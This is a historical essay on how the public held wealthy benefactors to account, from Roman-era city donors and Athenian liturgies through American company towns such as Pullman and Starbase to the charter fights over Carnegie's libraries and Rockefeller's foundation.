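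The cash handouts are harder to reconcile with a community of equals, because people collected their coins in public and received different amounts according to their status. At Sillyon, in the south, donors paid ordinary citizens least, a group called *ekklesiastai* ("assembly men") more, and councillors and elders most. Other donors varied their gifts by sex and age. *The emergence of cash distributions in the civic euergetism of the Roman imperial east* quotes an inscription about a man who gave each elder five denarii in place of a packed lunch, each woman eight assaria and each child four.

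Scholars have long disagreed about who the assembly men of Sillyon were. Some conclude that by then only a privileged group could attend assemblies. Zuiderhoek finds no trace of such a rule, and suggests that the word described citizens who attended often, mainly craftsmen and traders. If so, donors paid more to the people who turned up and made noise. Those people had professional associations, reserved seats in the theatre and a record of causing riots, which gave them some power to make the rich share. Peasants had much less of that power and received less money.

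Donors also tried to stop assemblies from redirecting their gifts. At Aphrodisias in the second century, Attalos Adrastos left the city more than 120,000 denarii and forbade anyone to move the capital or change its purpose, whether by a decree of the assembly, a letter or "violence of the mob". Zuiderhoek reads such clauses as proof that assemblies still had power, since donors would not have needed to forbid something assemblies could not do. He is surely right, but the clauses also show a donor using a gift to take a decision away from voters. Under Adrastos's terms, later generations could not vote to spend the money on something they needed more.

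### What could make a benefactor behave?

Withholding honours was the easiest sanction for citizens to use, because they decided who received them. A rich man could put up a statue of himself, but only the citizens could vote him one. Elite families often died out and newcomers replaced them, so many donors badly needed public proof that they belonged. Zuiderhoek cites an inscription from Ephesus in which the people declined to honour a benefactor, Vedius Antoninus. Vedius complained to the emperor Antoninus Pius, who wrote to the Ephesians that they did not appreciate Vedius properly. Withholding honour clearly hurt, but a donor could appeal to a friend more powerful than the citizens.

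The rich also competed with one another for honour, so a donor's rivals had every reason to point out publicly any flaw in a portico he had funded. This check, like Taylor's competitive model of charity, requires several givers of similar wealth. It also weakens if the leading family stops caring what its neighbours think.

Crowds could threaten a rich man with violence as well as refuse him a statue. During a grain shortage, probably in the 70s or 80s, a crowd in Prusa set out to stone Dio and burn down his house, but turned back on the way. He answered them in the speech known as Oration 46, saying that he had no hoard of grain, that he had performed more public services than anyone, and that the city should appoint rich men who had not yet served to look after the market. He also warned them that Roman governors heard about everything that happened in the cities.

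A threatening crowd does not amount to accountability in Grant and Keohane's sense, but the one at Prusa came close because Dio accepted its standard. He never denied that the rich owed the city something in a famine, but argued that he had already paid and told the crowd whom to ask next. The Roman governor might intervene to punish rioters, but he might also take power away from the council, so the rich had reason to settle quarrels early.

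Roman law made some promises to cities enforceable. Lawyers called a one-sided promise to a city a *pollicitatio*, and Justinian's Digest, a collection of legal opinions published in 533, devotes a chapter to it (50.12). A promise was binding if the donor made it in return for an honour, whether the city had already voted it or was about to, or for another good reason, such as a fire or earthquake. Otherwise it bound him only once he began the work. A donor who delayed could owe interest, and he could not take back anything he had handed over. The jurist Pomponius credits Trajan with the rule that a man who promised a building in return for an honour had to finish it, and that his heirs had to if he didn't.

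This partly solves the commitment problem. The city gave the donor something, and he lost the right to change his mind, whereas modern founders who announce that they will give away their shares are usually still free in law to keep them. The Digest records the rules, not how often people obeyed them, but Pliny's letters show officials applying the same idea. At Nicaea, Pliny found a half-built theatre that had already cost more than ten million sesterces and was cracking and sinking. Private citizens had promised to add halls and a colonnade. Trajan told him to make them keep their promises once the theatre was finished.

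Some payments were compulsory, such as the entry fee that new councillors and magistrates owed in many cities. Pliny reports that certain extra councillors in his province paid 1,000 or 2,000 denarii each. When he asked whether all new councillors should pay, Trajan told him to follow each city's own law. These fees gave cities a reliable income, but they also confirmed that office was for people who could afford it.

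Governors audited the cities too. Soon after he arrived, Pliny went through Prusa's spending, revenues and debtors, and found that private individuals were holding large sums of public money. Such audits could only benefit ordinary citizens. But governors answered to the emperor, who wanted order more than he wanted active citizens, so the officials who made donors keep their promises also made it harder for the poor to organise. After a serious fire in Nicomedia, Pliny proposed a fire brigade of 150 men, but Trajan refused because associations in the province had a history of turning political. Pliny also disapproved of rich men who invited a thousand or more common people to family celebrations and gave them money, and Trajan shared his concern.

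### Athens and the compulsory gift

Some five centuries earlier, the democracy of classical Athens had instead assigned expensive public duties, called liturgies, to rich men whether or not they wanted a political career. One man might have to train and pay a chorus for the theatre, another to supply oil for a gymnasium, and a third to equip and maintain a warship for a year. *Munificence in democratic and oligarchic systems of the ancient world* (Maehle 2018) describes the liturgies as a kind of honorary tax. A man who spent more than the required minimum could claim to be a benefactor.

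Maehle's main point is that Athens reduced the political return on generosity by compelling all the rich to pay, since people earn more gratitude when they give freely. Compulsion also spread the gratitude among hundreds of men, many with no ambitions. Aristotle, by contrast, advised anyone who wanted to secure an oligarchy to attach heavy expenses to the highest offices, so that common people would accept their exclusion and not resent rulers who had paid so much. Rome worked much like this. Magistrates spent lavishly on games and buildings to win the next election, then recovered the money by extracting it from the provinces.

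Many Athenians hid their wealth to avoid paying for liturgies. A man assigned a liturgy could use a procedure called *antidosis*, or exchange, if he thought the magistrates had passed over someone richer. He challenged the richer man to take on the liturgy or swap estates, and if the man refused both, a jury decided which of them should pay. Each had to swear to an inventory of his property, and the challenger could inspect the other's. In *Against Phaenippus*, a speech that survives among the works of Demosthenes, the challenger describes walking round his opponent's large farm and sealing the storerooms, and accuses him of breaking the seals. Historians doubt that many people exchanged estates, but the threat gave rich Athenians a reason to expose each other's hidden wealth.

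The four questions separate the Athenian arrangement from the later ones.

| Arrangement | Who sets the amount? | Who chooses the use? | Who can withdraw it? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athenian liturgy | The city sets the task, and the rich man decides whether to exceed it | The city | The citizens, by changing the law | The courts, with help from other rich men through antidosis |
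| Fee for taking office | The city's law | Usually the council | The city, by changing its law | The city or the governor |
| Promise made for an honour | The donor, perhaps after bargaining | The donor, with the assembly's consent | Nobody, once the promise binds | Roman officials, at the city's request |
| Salutaris's endowment | Salutaris | Salutaris, with the assembly's consent | Neither side, though he kept the capital | The city against his heirs, and Rome against anyone who changed the terms |

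The Athenian system depended on citizens who could outvote the rich and juries who would rule against them, and it did not survive the fall of the democracy in the late fourth century BC. The city stopped assigning choruses to a range of wealthy men and put a single official in charge of the festivals, the *agonothetes*, who still spent lavishly but received all the gratitude himself.

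## Wages, housing and local government from one employer in company towns

A company town had one employer and nobody of similar wealth to criticise it, whereas a benefactor in the Greek cities of the Roman Empire had rivals who watched for flaws in his porticoes. Boyd's *The Company Town* describes American coal camps where the mine owner also provided the houses and the store, hired the police, collected the rubbish, and answered or ignored complaints. Miners could rent a house only while they worked for the company and stayed on good terms with it. The company could usually end the lease with five days' notice, and it commonly evicted strikers.

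In an ordinary town, a miner who quarrels with his foreman may lose his job, but he keeps his house and his credit with the grocer, and he can complain to a council that doesn't work for the mine. In a company town he can lose all three within a week, and the people who hear his complaint work for the company. Better housing strengthens the company's hold because he has more to lose. But the threat is weak if a mine in the next valley will offer him the same package, so the power a company gains from controlling all of these depends on what workers can get elsewhere.

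### Pullman, Illinois

George Pullman, who made railway sleeping cars, started building a town for his workers near Chicago in 1880. By September 1884 it had 8,203 residents. The economist Richard Ely visited for ten days and, in *Pullman* (1885), admired the brick houses, shaded streets and sewage system. The death rate was about seven per thousand a year, compared with fifteen in the rest of the township, though a town full of young workers would have had a lower rate anyway.

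Pullman's town was not strictly a benefaction, since he expected a return of at least 6% on everything he built, and even the library charged three dollars a year. His supporters called it philanthropy because they argued that other employers would copy a model town only if it made a profit.

Unskilled labourers, perhaps a quarter of the population, earned $1.30 a day, and many mechanics earned $2.50 or $2.75. Most tenants paid between $14 and $25 a month in rent, although the cheapest two-room flats cost $4.50. A labourer earned about $34 for 26 days' work, so a five-room cottage at $17 would have taken half his pay. The same cottage would have taken about a quarter of the pay of a mechanic on $2.50 a day. Ely thought rents were about three-fifths of those in Chicago.

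The company owned every building and could end any lease with ten days' notice, without giving a reason. Residents elected the school trustees, but all except one were officers of Pullman's businesses. When some men tried to set up a mutual fund to insure themselves against accidents, the authorities discouraged it. A Baptist minister who publicly took the side of an evicted family soon lost his congregation. There was no newspaper, and an official told Ely that the company would not allow one outside its influence. The men believed that company spies were watching them, so Ely got shoemakers talking by taking his wife's boots to one after another to have the buttons sewn on. He heard many grievances, but nobody would put his name to one. He called the arrangement "benevolent, well wishing feudalism".

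Ely visited when work was steady, pay was prompt, and most skilled men said they were fairly satisfied with their earnings. He still found many complaints, and people afraid to make them, which suggests that people kept quiet because of the company's control rather than its amenities.

### Wage cuts, a strike and a court case

According to the Illinois State Museum's *Pullman Company's Statement*, the company employed 5,816 men at Pullman when the depression of 1893 began and paid them $305,000 a month, or about $52 each. It then laid off many workers and cut wages by about a quarter on average, but did not reduce rents. For a man on average pay, the $17 monthly rent on a cottage rose from a third of his wages to more than two-fifths, even if he still worked full time.

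Pullman workers asked the company to restore their old wages or lower their rents. The company replied that wages and rents were separate matters, according to an extract from the federal inquiry in the Illinois State Museum's *In a House Divided, 1850-1890*. George Pullman's statement in *The Strike at Pullman* that only a third of the shop employees were tenants partly supports that reply. But the company had cut those tenants' wages while also setting their rent, which was their largest bill, and they could hardly move to a cheaper landlord without risking their jobs.

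In March 1894 large numbers of Pullman's workers joined the American Railway Union, the first time in the town's history that they had tried to organise. They went on strike on 11 May, a day after the company laid off three members of the committee that had presented their complaints. The union's members across the country then refused to handle trains with Pullman cars. The federal government obtained a court order against the boycott and sent in the army, and the strike collapsed in July. Anyone who wanted work at Pullman afterwards had to leave the union.

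George Pullman refused arbitration throughout. In his *Testimony before the U.S. Strike Commission*, he agreed that the company had made money over the previous year, but said that no third party should decide whether the shops ran at a loss. The commission, which President Cleveland had appointed, found that rents were 20% to 25% higher than for similar homes nearby, ignoring the town's beauty and sanitation. Ely's lower estimate was nine years old and took those features into account, so the two are hard to compare. The commission's *Report from the Commission to Investigate the Chicago Strike* recommended that employers consult their workers and explain any wage cuts.

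The attorney general of Illinois went further and asked the courts to revoke the Pullman company's charter, arguing that a firm chartered to make railway cars had no power to own a town. The company answered that it could not have attracted skilled workers without houses and had not built them for profit, although visitors in the 1880s had heard otherwise. In *People ex rel. Moloney v. Pullman's Palace-Car Co*, the Supreme Court of Illinois ruled against the company in October 1898, with three judges dissenting. The majority accepted that the company's motives might have been partly charitable, but held that one corporation's ownership of all the streets, schools, churches and homes was "incompatible with the theory and spirit of our institutions". Private builders and shopkeepers would have served the workers if the company had left them room. The company sold the houses over the next decade.

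The judges distinguished Pullman, on a railway line just outside Chicago, from remote mines and sawmills, where an employer might have to provide housing. That exception covered places where workers had the fewest alternatives.

### How much could coal companies charge?

Fishback (1986), in *Did Coal Miners "Owe Their Souls to the Company Store"?*, found that competition from other stores and mines considerably limited prices at company stores, and that miners were generally not in debt to the store. Many people had believed that isolated mining companies underpaid their workers and then overcharged them at the store. Boyd reports that company stores in southern West Virginia charged 4.2% more for food than independent stores in 1922. Companies that provided unusually good sanitation, such as flush toilets, paid about 3.4% less, so miners apparently paid for the better sanitation through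 lower wages.

Boyd's own results are less favourable. He found food prices up to 15% lower in coalfields where few miners lived in company towns. After adjusting for those prices, incomes in a district such as Illinois were about 70% higher than in the company-town districts. He suggests that miners moved easily between mines in one coalfield but not between coalfields, which would have made a bad employer easier to escape than a bad region. Illinois also had a strong miners' union, so company towns may not explain the whole gap.

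Store prices are also only part of the question. A company could charge fair prices and still evict anyone who joined a union.

### Ludlow and the company's own representatives

The Colorado Fuel and Iron Company, in which the Rockefeller family was the largest shareholder, ran mining camps in southern Colorado. Miners there went on strike in September 1913 for higher pay and recognition of their union, the United Mine Workers. They also demanded enforcement of the state's existing mining laws and the right to choose their own shops, lodgings and doctors. The mining companies evicted them, and thousands of people spent the winter in tents on land the union had rented.

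On 20 April 1914, National Guard troops and company guards attacked the tent colony at Ludlow and set it on fire. Two women and eleven children suffocated while hiding in a pit beneath a tent. About twenty people died that day, and armed miners fought the companies' men for ten days until President Wilson sent federal troops. The union called off the strike in December without winning recognition.

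After the publicity badly damaged his reputation, John D. Rockefeller Jr. hired the Canadian labour expert Mackenzie King, through the Rockefeller Foundation, to design an alternative. Under King's 1915 plan, miners elected representatives by secret ballot, roughly one for every 150 workers. The representatives sat with an equal number of managers on committees for safety, housing and health, recreation, and the settlement of disputes. A worker with a grievance could appeal to the company's president and then to outside arbitration. The plan also let miners shop where they liked and forbade managers to punish them for belonging to a union. That autumn, more than four-fifths of the miners who voted accepted it.

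The plan gave workers more say over houses, wash-houses and unfair foremen than they had had before, but it may also have replaced the voice they had been demanding. It was a large improvement on Pullman in 1885, where nobody would sign a complaint. It also contained some accountability by Bovens's definition, because an outside arbitrator could rule against a manager.

The company promised to match its competitors' wages, so in practice its miners depended on gains that the United Mine Workers won elsewhere. Ben Selekman and Mary van Kleeck studied the mines for the Russell Sage Foundation in the early 1920s and found that the workers' representatives had little part in setting pay. The company had written the representation plan and paid its costs. The representatives had no funds or staff of their own and could not call a strike, so if the company ignored them, they could do little but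 repeat their requests.

The miners evidently noticed the difference. Many joined strikes in 1919, 1922 and 1927, and in 1933, when federal law gave them more protection, they chose the United Mine Workers over the plan. The plan had kept an independent union from negotiating with the company for nearly two decades, but miners still wanted one. Running elections and arguing with managers under the plan may even have taught them to organise.

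Other companies copied Rockefeller's plan, often to keep unions out. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, or Wagner Act, outlawed such arrangements by forbidding employers to dominate or fund a labour organisation or interfere with its running. Its sponsor, Senator Robert Wagner, argued that workers could not bargain through a body their employer controlled. The ban applied even when the employer was kind and the committee was popular.

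The ban is broad enough to cover employer-created committees that may appeal to workers who want a say but not a union. In 1992, the National Labor Relations Board ruled against several such committees at Electromation, an Indiana manufacturer. Congress voted in 1996 to relax the rule, but President Clinton vetoed the bill. The case for a strict ban is strongest where an employer also controls housing and local government, since workers there have nowhere else to take a dispute.

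### Free speech on a private street

The Wagner Act protected organising at work. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946) the US Supreme Court considered speech in the streets of Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile owned by a shipbuilding company. The town had houses, sewers and a row of shops, and the company paid a deputy sheriff to police it. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, was handing out religious literature near the post office when company staff told her she needed a permit and would not get one. She refused to leave, and the deputy arrested her for trespassing.

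The court overturned her conviction by five votes to three. Justice Hugo Black reasoned that people in company towns need information as much as other citizens do, and that an owner who opens property to the general public cannot use trespass law to suppress speech there. Pullman's residents could have used such a ruling to distribute a newspaper.

The Marsh ruling would not have saved their jobs, because it stopped the state from punishing Marsh on the company's behalf, and the constitution doesn't stop a private employer from dismissing a worker for what he says. In *Hudgens v. NLRB* (1976) the court also refused to apply the rule to a shopping centre, limiting it to places where a company has taken over practically all the functions of a town.

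### Better jobs elsewhere and secret ballots

Legal cases show what a company may not do. Two studies of rural Latin America measure how much the behaviour of companies and their workers depended on what the workers could get elsewhere and on whether their votes were secret.

The United Fruit Company held about 9% of Costa Rica from 1899 to 1984. It was the only employer on its land and required its workers to live there. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten (2020), in *Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development*, compared households on either side of part of its boundary that the government redrew in 1904. The new line was meant to follow a river, but officials avoided splitting existing plots, so similar neighbouring plots ended up on different sides more or less by chance. In 1973 households on the company's side were 29% less likely to be poor. A little over half of the gap closed over the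 next four decades, mostly after the company left.

The company spent more per pupil and per patient than the government did, sometimes twice as much. According to its annual reports, it did so because workers kept leaving, many of them to pick coffee. A 1925 report recommended schools, gardens and entertainment to keep married men on the plantations. Places where workers had better alternatives in 1973 were less poor in 2000 and 2011. The published version, by Méndez and Van Patten (2022), likewise concludes that the company invested more when workers could move more easily.

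Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten built an economic model to estimate the company's effect on the whole country. In the model, the company raised national welfare by 2.9%, but it would have reduced welfare by 6% if workers had been half as mobile. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, unlike the comparison across the boundary. In the model, an employer with no local competitors pays low wages and makes up for them with schools and clinics, which workers cannot take with them when they leave.

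*Politically Incorrect Paper of the Day* (2019), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, describes similar findings from Jamshedpur, the Indian town that the Tata family built around its steelworks. Neither result is about political voice. In Colombia, where United Fruit also had plantations, the army shot striking banana workers in 1928.

The evidence from Chile is about landlords' influence over their workers' votes. Many Chilean farm workers were *inquilinos*, who lived on a landlord's estate under long and often hereditary arrangements. Baland and Robinson (2006) argue in *Land and Power* that because a landlord cannot watch his workers all day, he pays them a little more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they work hard for fear of losing the job. That fear also gives him a hold over their votes, much like that of the political machines Stokes described. He pays nothing extra for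 their obedience, so a political party can buy votes more cheaply from him than from independent farmers.

Chile introduced an effective secret ballot in 1958. Baland and Robinson compared election results by municipality in 1957 and 1965. The right-wing parties that landlords favoured lost about 16 percentage points in the half of municipalities with fewer inquilinos and about 30 in the half with more. Before the reform, those parties' vote share was about six points higher in municipalities where the share of inquilinos was one standard deviation higher. By 1965 this link had disappeared.

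The right was losing ground all over Chile by 1965, but its losses were much larger among dependent workers, which a national swing would not explain. Baland and Robinson had no figures for how many inquilinos were registered to vote, so they tried several assumptions. Their results are weaker when they allow each province to follow its own trend. Bellemare's *Land and Politics* quotes a follow-up paper that found land prices also fell, by about 26%, in the areas where these arrangements were most common, which suggests that buyers had been paying for the workers' votes as well as the land.

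This is the clearest support in the company-town evidence for the third version of the substitution claim, in which benefits accompany power that comes from another source. Inquilinos kept the same landlords and mostly the same homes after 1958, so the secret ballot should have made little difference if gratitude had decided their votes.

The two checks had different effects. Costa Rican workers who could leave got better clinics but no obvious say in running them. The Chilean ballot let workers vote freely but did not give them anywhere else to live.

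### Bournville and Hershey

Some owners built good towns without trying to keep all of this power. The chocolate maker George Cadbury, a Quaker, began building the village of Bournville, outside Birmingham, in the 1890s. He let houses to people who worked elsewhere, and soon fewer than half of the householders worked at his factory. In 1900 he gave the estate to a trust that had to spend its income on housing. Residents could therefore keep their homes if they quit Cadbury's, and Birmingham had plenty of other employers. Cadbury still kept a good deal of influence. He chose the first trustees from his family, and nobody could open a pub in the village.

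Milton Hershey founded a town around his chocolate factory in Pennsylvania in 1903 and sold houses to many of his workers, but the town never had its own elected council. When workers occupied the factory in 1937, loyal employees and the dairy farmers who supplied it drove them out with clubs. By then Hershey had given his fortune to a trust for an orphans' school, and the trust controlled the company.

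In 2002 the trustees of Milton Hershey's charitable trust tried to sell the Hershey chocolate company. Residents feared losing the factory and protested, and Pennsylvania's elected attorney general, who supervises charities, won a court order blocking a sale. The trustees turned down a bid of $12.5 billion, and most of them soon lost their seats. Although Hershey had died in 1945, a court could enforce his gift against the trustees because he had put it into a legal trust and a public official had the power to sue.

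### Starbase, Texas

Starbase, the newest American company town, has an elected government. In May 2025 residents around the SpaceX launch site in south Texas voted 212 to 6 to form the city, according to The Barbed Wire's *Well, Elon Musk Got What He Wanted. Starbase Is Texas’ Newest City*. SpaceX owned nearly all the houses in the old village there. In The Texas Tribune's *SpaceX workers in South Texas vote yes to create City of Starbase* (2025), a woman who said that neither she nor her partner worked for the company was sure they were the only two who had voted no. The count suggests that about four others did too.

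Secret ballots do little when voters have no choice of candidates. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the three people who ran for mayor and commissioner in 2025 had no opponents. No one filed to challenge the incumbents in 2026, so the city moved to cancel the election, according to Texas Scorecard's *SpaceX City to Cancel Election After No Challengers Emerge*. Residents may be content. SpaceX's engineers can probably find good jobs elsewhere, and the Costa Rican evidence suggests that this should encourage the company to treat them well. But an employee who ran against the mayor would be opposing a vice-president of the company, and in most cases would also be renting from it.

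Unlike Pullman, Starbase has the legal powers of a city. *Elon Musk's Texas city Starbase staffing up to build its own government* (Koithan, 2026) reports that the city is hiring a part-time judge and a prosecutor. The city can also decide how much tax its largest landowner, SpaceX, pays. SpaceX has asked for a property tax break on a gas-fired power plant and computing centre that will initially cost about $24 billion. *SpaceX seeks tax break from Texas city, led by SpaceX executives* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that two of the three commissioners who will consider the request work for the company. Texas law normally requires local officials with a substantial interest in a business to declare it and abstain, but they need not abstain when a majority of members declare a similar interest. SpaceX's own staff can therefore waive its tax, so whatever it pays is close to a gift in practice.

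People outside Starbase's city limits have no vote there, though some landowners worry about the environmental effects of its plans to expand (Leaños, 2026, *Elon Musk's Starbase wants to expand in south Texas*). They have to rely on the county, the state or a neighbouring city with something to bargain with. Brownsville, about 20 miles away, had land. In August 2026 it agreed to give up its authority over roughly 445 acres in return for up to $220 million towards water and wastewater projects (Garcia, 2026, *SpaceX to fund Brownsville water projects in exchange for land*). The money was payment under a deal that the city could have refused. The site for which SpaceX now wants the tax break covers about 444 acres inside Starbase and is probably the same land. The commission has scheduled its hearing for 9 December.

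## Gifts with conditions and public resistance in the Gilded Age

Residents of a company town could hardly refuse what the company offered, since it was usually their landlord as well as their employer. Andrew Carnegie, the Pittsburgh steelmaker, gave libraries to some 1,400 American communities. Most of them had never depended on him, so their councils and voters were free to say no. Congress was just as free to refuse John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, when he asked it to charter a foundation. Both men gave enormous sums while many Americans were angry about how they had made their money.

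### Carnegie's argument and the Homestead strike

Carnegie explained his giving in *The Gospel of Wealth*, an essay he first published in 1889 as "Wealth". He thought competition inevitably put great fortunes in the hands of a few able people, and that everyone gained from the cheap goods that followed. The only question left was what the few should do with money they could not sensibly spend. He argued that leaving it to their children spoiled them, and that leaving it to charity at death often failed and deserved no thanks, because the donor would probably have taken the money with him if he could. A rich man should therefore live modestly, provide moderately for his family and give away the rest in his lifetime, as "the mere agent and trustee for his poorer brethren".

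The poor might have preferred higher wages to libraries. Carnegie answered with the example of the Cooper Institute, which the industrialist Peter Cooper had founded to give free education in New York. He argued that if Cooper had paid out the same sum in wages, people would have wasted much of it on "the indulgence of appetite", and even the money they spent on their homes would have done less good than the institute. His case depends on the claim that a rich man can do better for the poor "than they would or could do for themselves". Anyone who doubts that, or who thinks people should decide for themselves even if they decide badly, has no reason to prefer the library to the wages.

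A legal trustee can be taken to court for misusing money, but the rich man whom Carnegie called a trustee answers only to his conscience and to public opinion. Carnegie expected the public to judge rich men correctly most of the time. He also wanted steep taxes on large estates, and borrowed a line about Shylock to suggest that the state should take half of a millionaire's hoard. He accepted disgrace and taxation as penalties for a rich man who keeps his money until he dies, but proposed no penalty for one who earns it badly or gives it away foolishly.

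Three years later Carnegie's company demanded wage cuts at its steelworks in Homestead, near Pittsburgh, and set out to remove the union. While Carnegie was in Scotland, his chairman, Henry Clay Frick, locked the workers out and hired 300 guards from the Pinkerton detective agency. The guards arrived by river barge on 6 July 1892 and fought a gun battle with the workers that killed about ten people. The governor sent in the state militia, the company reopened the mill with replacement workers, and the union gave up in November.

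Carnegie later told a federal commission that he had been on holiday and had played no part. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2014), a post on a pro-union blog, calls this a lie, because he had ordered Frick to break the union while he was away. *The First Carnegie Library Opens in America* quotes an editorial from the time, which said that "ten thousand Carnegie public libraries" would not make up for the lockout.

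Homestead got its own library in 1898. According to Wikipedia's *Carnegie library*, Carnegie Steel owned and maintained the libraries in three of its mill towns, Homestead, Braddock and Duquesne, and delivered the coal to heat them. Workers there used a library that belonged to their employer, much as they would have in Pullman.

### A library in return for a yearly tax

Elsewhere Carnegie required the town to supply a site and commit tax revenue every year equal to a tenth of his gift. A town that received $10,000 for a library building had to find $1,000 a year for books, staff and heating. After ten years it had put in as much as Carnegie had. At a discount rate of 5%, a promise to pay $1,000 a year forever is worth $20,000, twice the value of his gift. Many of the buildings still took his name, although he did not insist on it.

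Carnegie's secretary, James Bertram, ran the programme by post. He sent each town that applied a questionnaire about its population, its existing library and the sum it would pledge. According to the Digital Public Library of America's exhibition *Funding Carnegie Libraries*, some towns wrote that they needed a library to compete with the saloons, and others that a rival town already had one. The need was often real. In Chatfield, Minnesota, the library shared rooms with a public lavatory, and the attendant doubled as librarian (Price, 2018, *Andrew Carnegie Built 1,700 Public Libraries*). Carnegie eventually paid for 1,689 libraries in the United States, according to a 2026 essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

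In 1881 Carnegie offered $250,000 to Pittsburgh, the first city to receive an offer, but it declined, saying it could not lawfully spend taxes on a library. According to LHRT News' *Libraries and Librarians* (2026), officials decided in 1886 that they could spend taxes on one after all, passed an ordinance and went back to Carnegie, who raised his offer to $1 million for a central library and four branches.

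Later refusals were mostly about money too. The West Virginia Encyclopedia reports that Bluefield and Williamson could not meet Carnegie's terms, and that Charleston's leaders thought $45,000 too little for a city of its importance. When Carnegie would not change the award, a bond proposal to raise more also failed. In Wheeling, labour leaders opposed the library because of Homestead. They campaigned successfully against the bond levy it needed, promising to make the city one place where Carnegie "can't get a monument with his money". In Detroit, according to Andrews, a union official complained that Carnegie should have shared the money with his workers while he was earning it.

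*Public libraries and political participation, 1870-1940* (Kevane and Sundstrom, 2016) describes fierce opposition over Homestead in some towns, and others where people objected to the permanent cost or had more urgent needs. It also reports that outright rejection was rare.

The Stanford Social Innovation Review essay praises the matching rule for securing local ownership, and the rule did make the library answerable to voters. They could reject the levy at the start and later vote out a council that ran the library badly. But Carnegie did not have to answer to them. He and Bertram set the amount and offered only a library, so a town that needed sewers more could not ask for them. Councils instead had to explain themselves to a private secretary in New York through questionnaires and pledges.

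The yearly pledge also limited how later councils could spend their budgets, a little like the clauses Attalos Adrastos used to try to bind the assembly of Aphrodisias. But it was much weaker, because Carnegie could refuse further grants but could not take the building back. Some towns evidently did the minimum. In 1915 the economist Alvin Johnson visited many Carnegie libraries for the Carnegie Corporation, which had taken over the programme, and found that many had fine buildings but offered little useful service. The corporation stopped funding new buildings in 1917.

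### Rockefeller asks Congress for a charter

Rockefeller could have set up his foundation under New York law, and his lawyer, Starr Murphy, expected little trouble there. But his chief adviser, Frederick Gates, preferred a charter from Congress. Gates thought that enemies who tried to stop a man from giving away his own money would only win him supporters. This account comes mainly from the Rockefeller Foundation's *Democracy & Philanthropy*, an official history that is sympathetic to the family but covers its critics at length.

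In 1909 Rockefeller signed a deed giving Standard Oil shares worth more than $50 million to his future foundation. Senator Jacob Gallinger introduced a bill to charter the foundation in March 1910. It would have allowed a few trustees to promote "any and all of the elements of human progress" at home and abroad. The timing was bad because the government was asking the Supreme Court to break up Standard Oil.

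Some critics made an early version of the substitution claim, arguing that if the foundation depended on company dividends, the charities it supported would protest whenever the government took those companies to court. Gallinger admitted that this was a serious point, but answered that Rockefeller had already given nearly $53 million to the General Education Board, which Congress had chartered in 1903, and that none of its beneficiaries had spoken up for Standard Oil. A western senator cited the chancellor of Syracuse University as a counterexample. The chancellor had attacked government regulation of corporations, and a Standard Oil executive was both a major donor to the university and the chairman of its trustees.

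Other critics wanted public control. Edward Devine, a leading figure in organised charity, proposed that the government help to choose the trustees, that the foundation spend its income every year, and that it close within about a century. Charles Eliot, the former president of Harvard, wanted a board of outside overseers. The Rockefellers conceded much of this in a revised bill in 1911. The table compares the terms they had accepted by early 1913 with those they obtained from New York a few months later.

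| Subject | Federal bill, January 1913 | New York charter, May 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | A limit of about $100 million | No limit |
| Income | The foundation had to spend it | The trustees could save it |
| Lifetime | Congress could make the foundation spend everything after 100 years | No limit |
| New trustees | A majority of nine public figures could veto them | The existing trustees chose them |
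| Changing the charter | Congress could amend or repeal it at will | Congress had no such power |

The veto was weaker than it looks. The nine people who would have held it were the president of the United States, the chief justice, the heads of the two houses of Congress, and the presidents of Harvard, Yale, Columbia, Johns Hopkins and Chicago. The five university presidents could have outvoted the four public officials. Rockefeller had founded Chicago, and the presidents of the other four universities could hope for his money.

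Even so, the federal bill offered the public far more control than it had over any comparable fortune. The attorney general, George Wickersham, opposed it, writing to President Taft in February 1911 that control of so much money by a few men might be "in the highest degree corrupt in its influence", and Taft agreed. The Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil that May. The bill's most stubborn opponent in the Senate was Weldon Heyburn of Idaho. He was close to the mining companies and opposed the eight-hour day, but he suspected that the foundation would help the Rockefellers avoid tax and keep Standard Oil alive.

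The House finally passed the bill by 152 votes to 65 on 20 January 1913. A Senate committee approved it, but a small group of senators kept it from a vote until the session ended. Rockefeller went to New York, where the legislature unanimously approved a simpler charter. The charter provoked little public reaction, according to EBSCO.

Rockefeller had revoked the 1909 deed when opposition appeared, and he gave the foundation its money only after he had a charter he liked. He could also bypass his critics, because a foundation chartered by any one state could operate in all of them. Senators who thought the public controls inadequate therefore ended up with a foundation that had none of those controls.

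### The Walsh Commission

In 1912 Congress created the Commission on Industrial Relations to investigate the causes of labour violence. Frank Walsh, a Kansas City lawyer, led it. After the deaths at Ludlow, Walsh called John D. Rockefeller Jr. to testify and published letters between the family's office and its managers in Colorado. Carnegie also testified.

These hearings came close to Bovens's idea of a forum, because the witnesses had to explain themselves to people who could ask further questions and make them produce documents. Such a forum is also vulnerable to political pressure. When Walsh announced that he would investigate the South, Senator Hoke Smith of Georgia tried to cut the commission's budget by three-quarters. The attempt failed, and Walsh held hearings in Georgia.

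The commission's staff calculated that the Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations had an income of at least $13.5 million a year, twice what the federal government spent on education and social services. Most of the Rockefeller trustees were salaried employees of the family or its foundations, and the family could remove them at any time. The staff argued that the foundations' money belonged to the American people because it came from low wages and high prices. They also argued that the Rockefeller Foundation had begun its study of industrial relations to promote Rockefeller's business interests.

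They also accused foundations of having a "benumbing effect" on citizens, citing relief for Belgium in the First World War. Private efforts had almost ceased, they wrote, as soon as the Rockefeller Foundation announced that it would help. This example is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and Americans went on to give millions of dollars to Belgian relief.

The staff wanted to abolish the big general-purpose foundations but could not define them in a way that spared other charities. They instead proposed requiring a federal charter for any non-profit body with several purposes and more than $1 million. The charter would limit the body's size, open its accounts to inspection, and require it to give Congress six months' notice before starting a new line of work.

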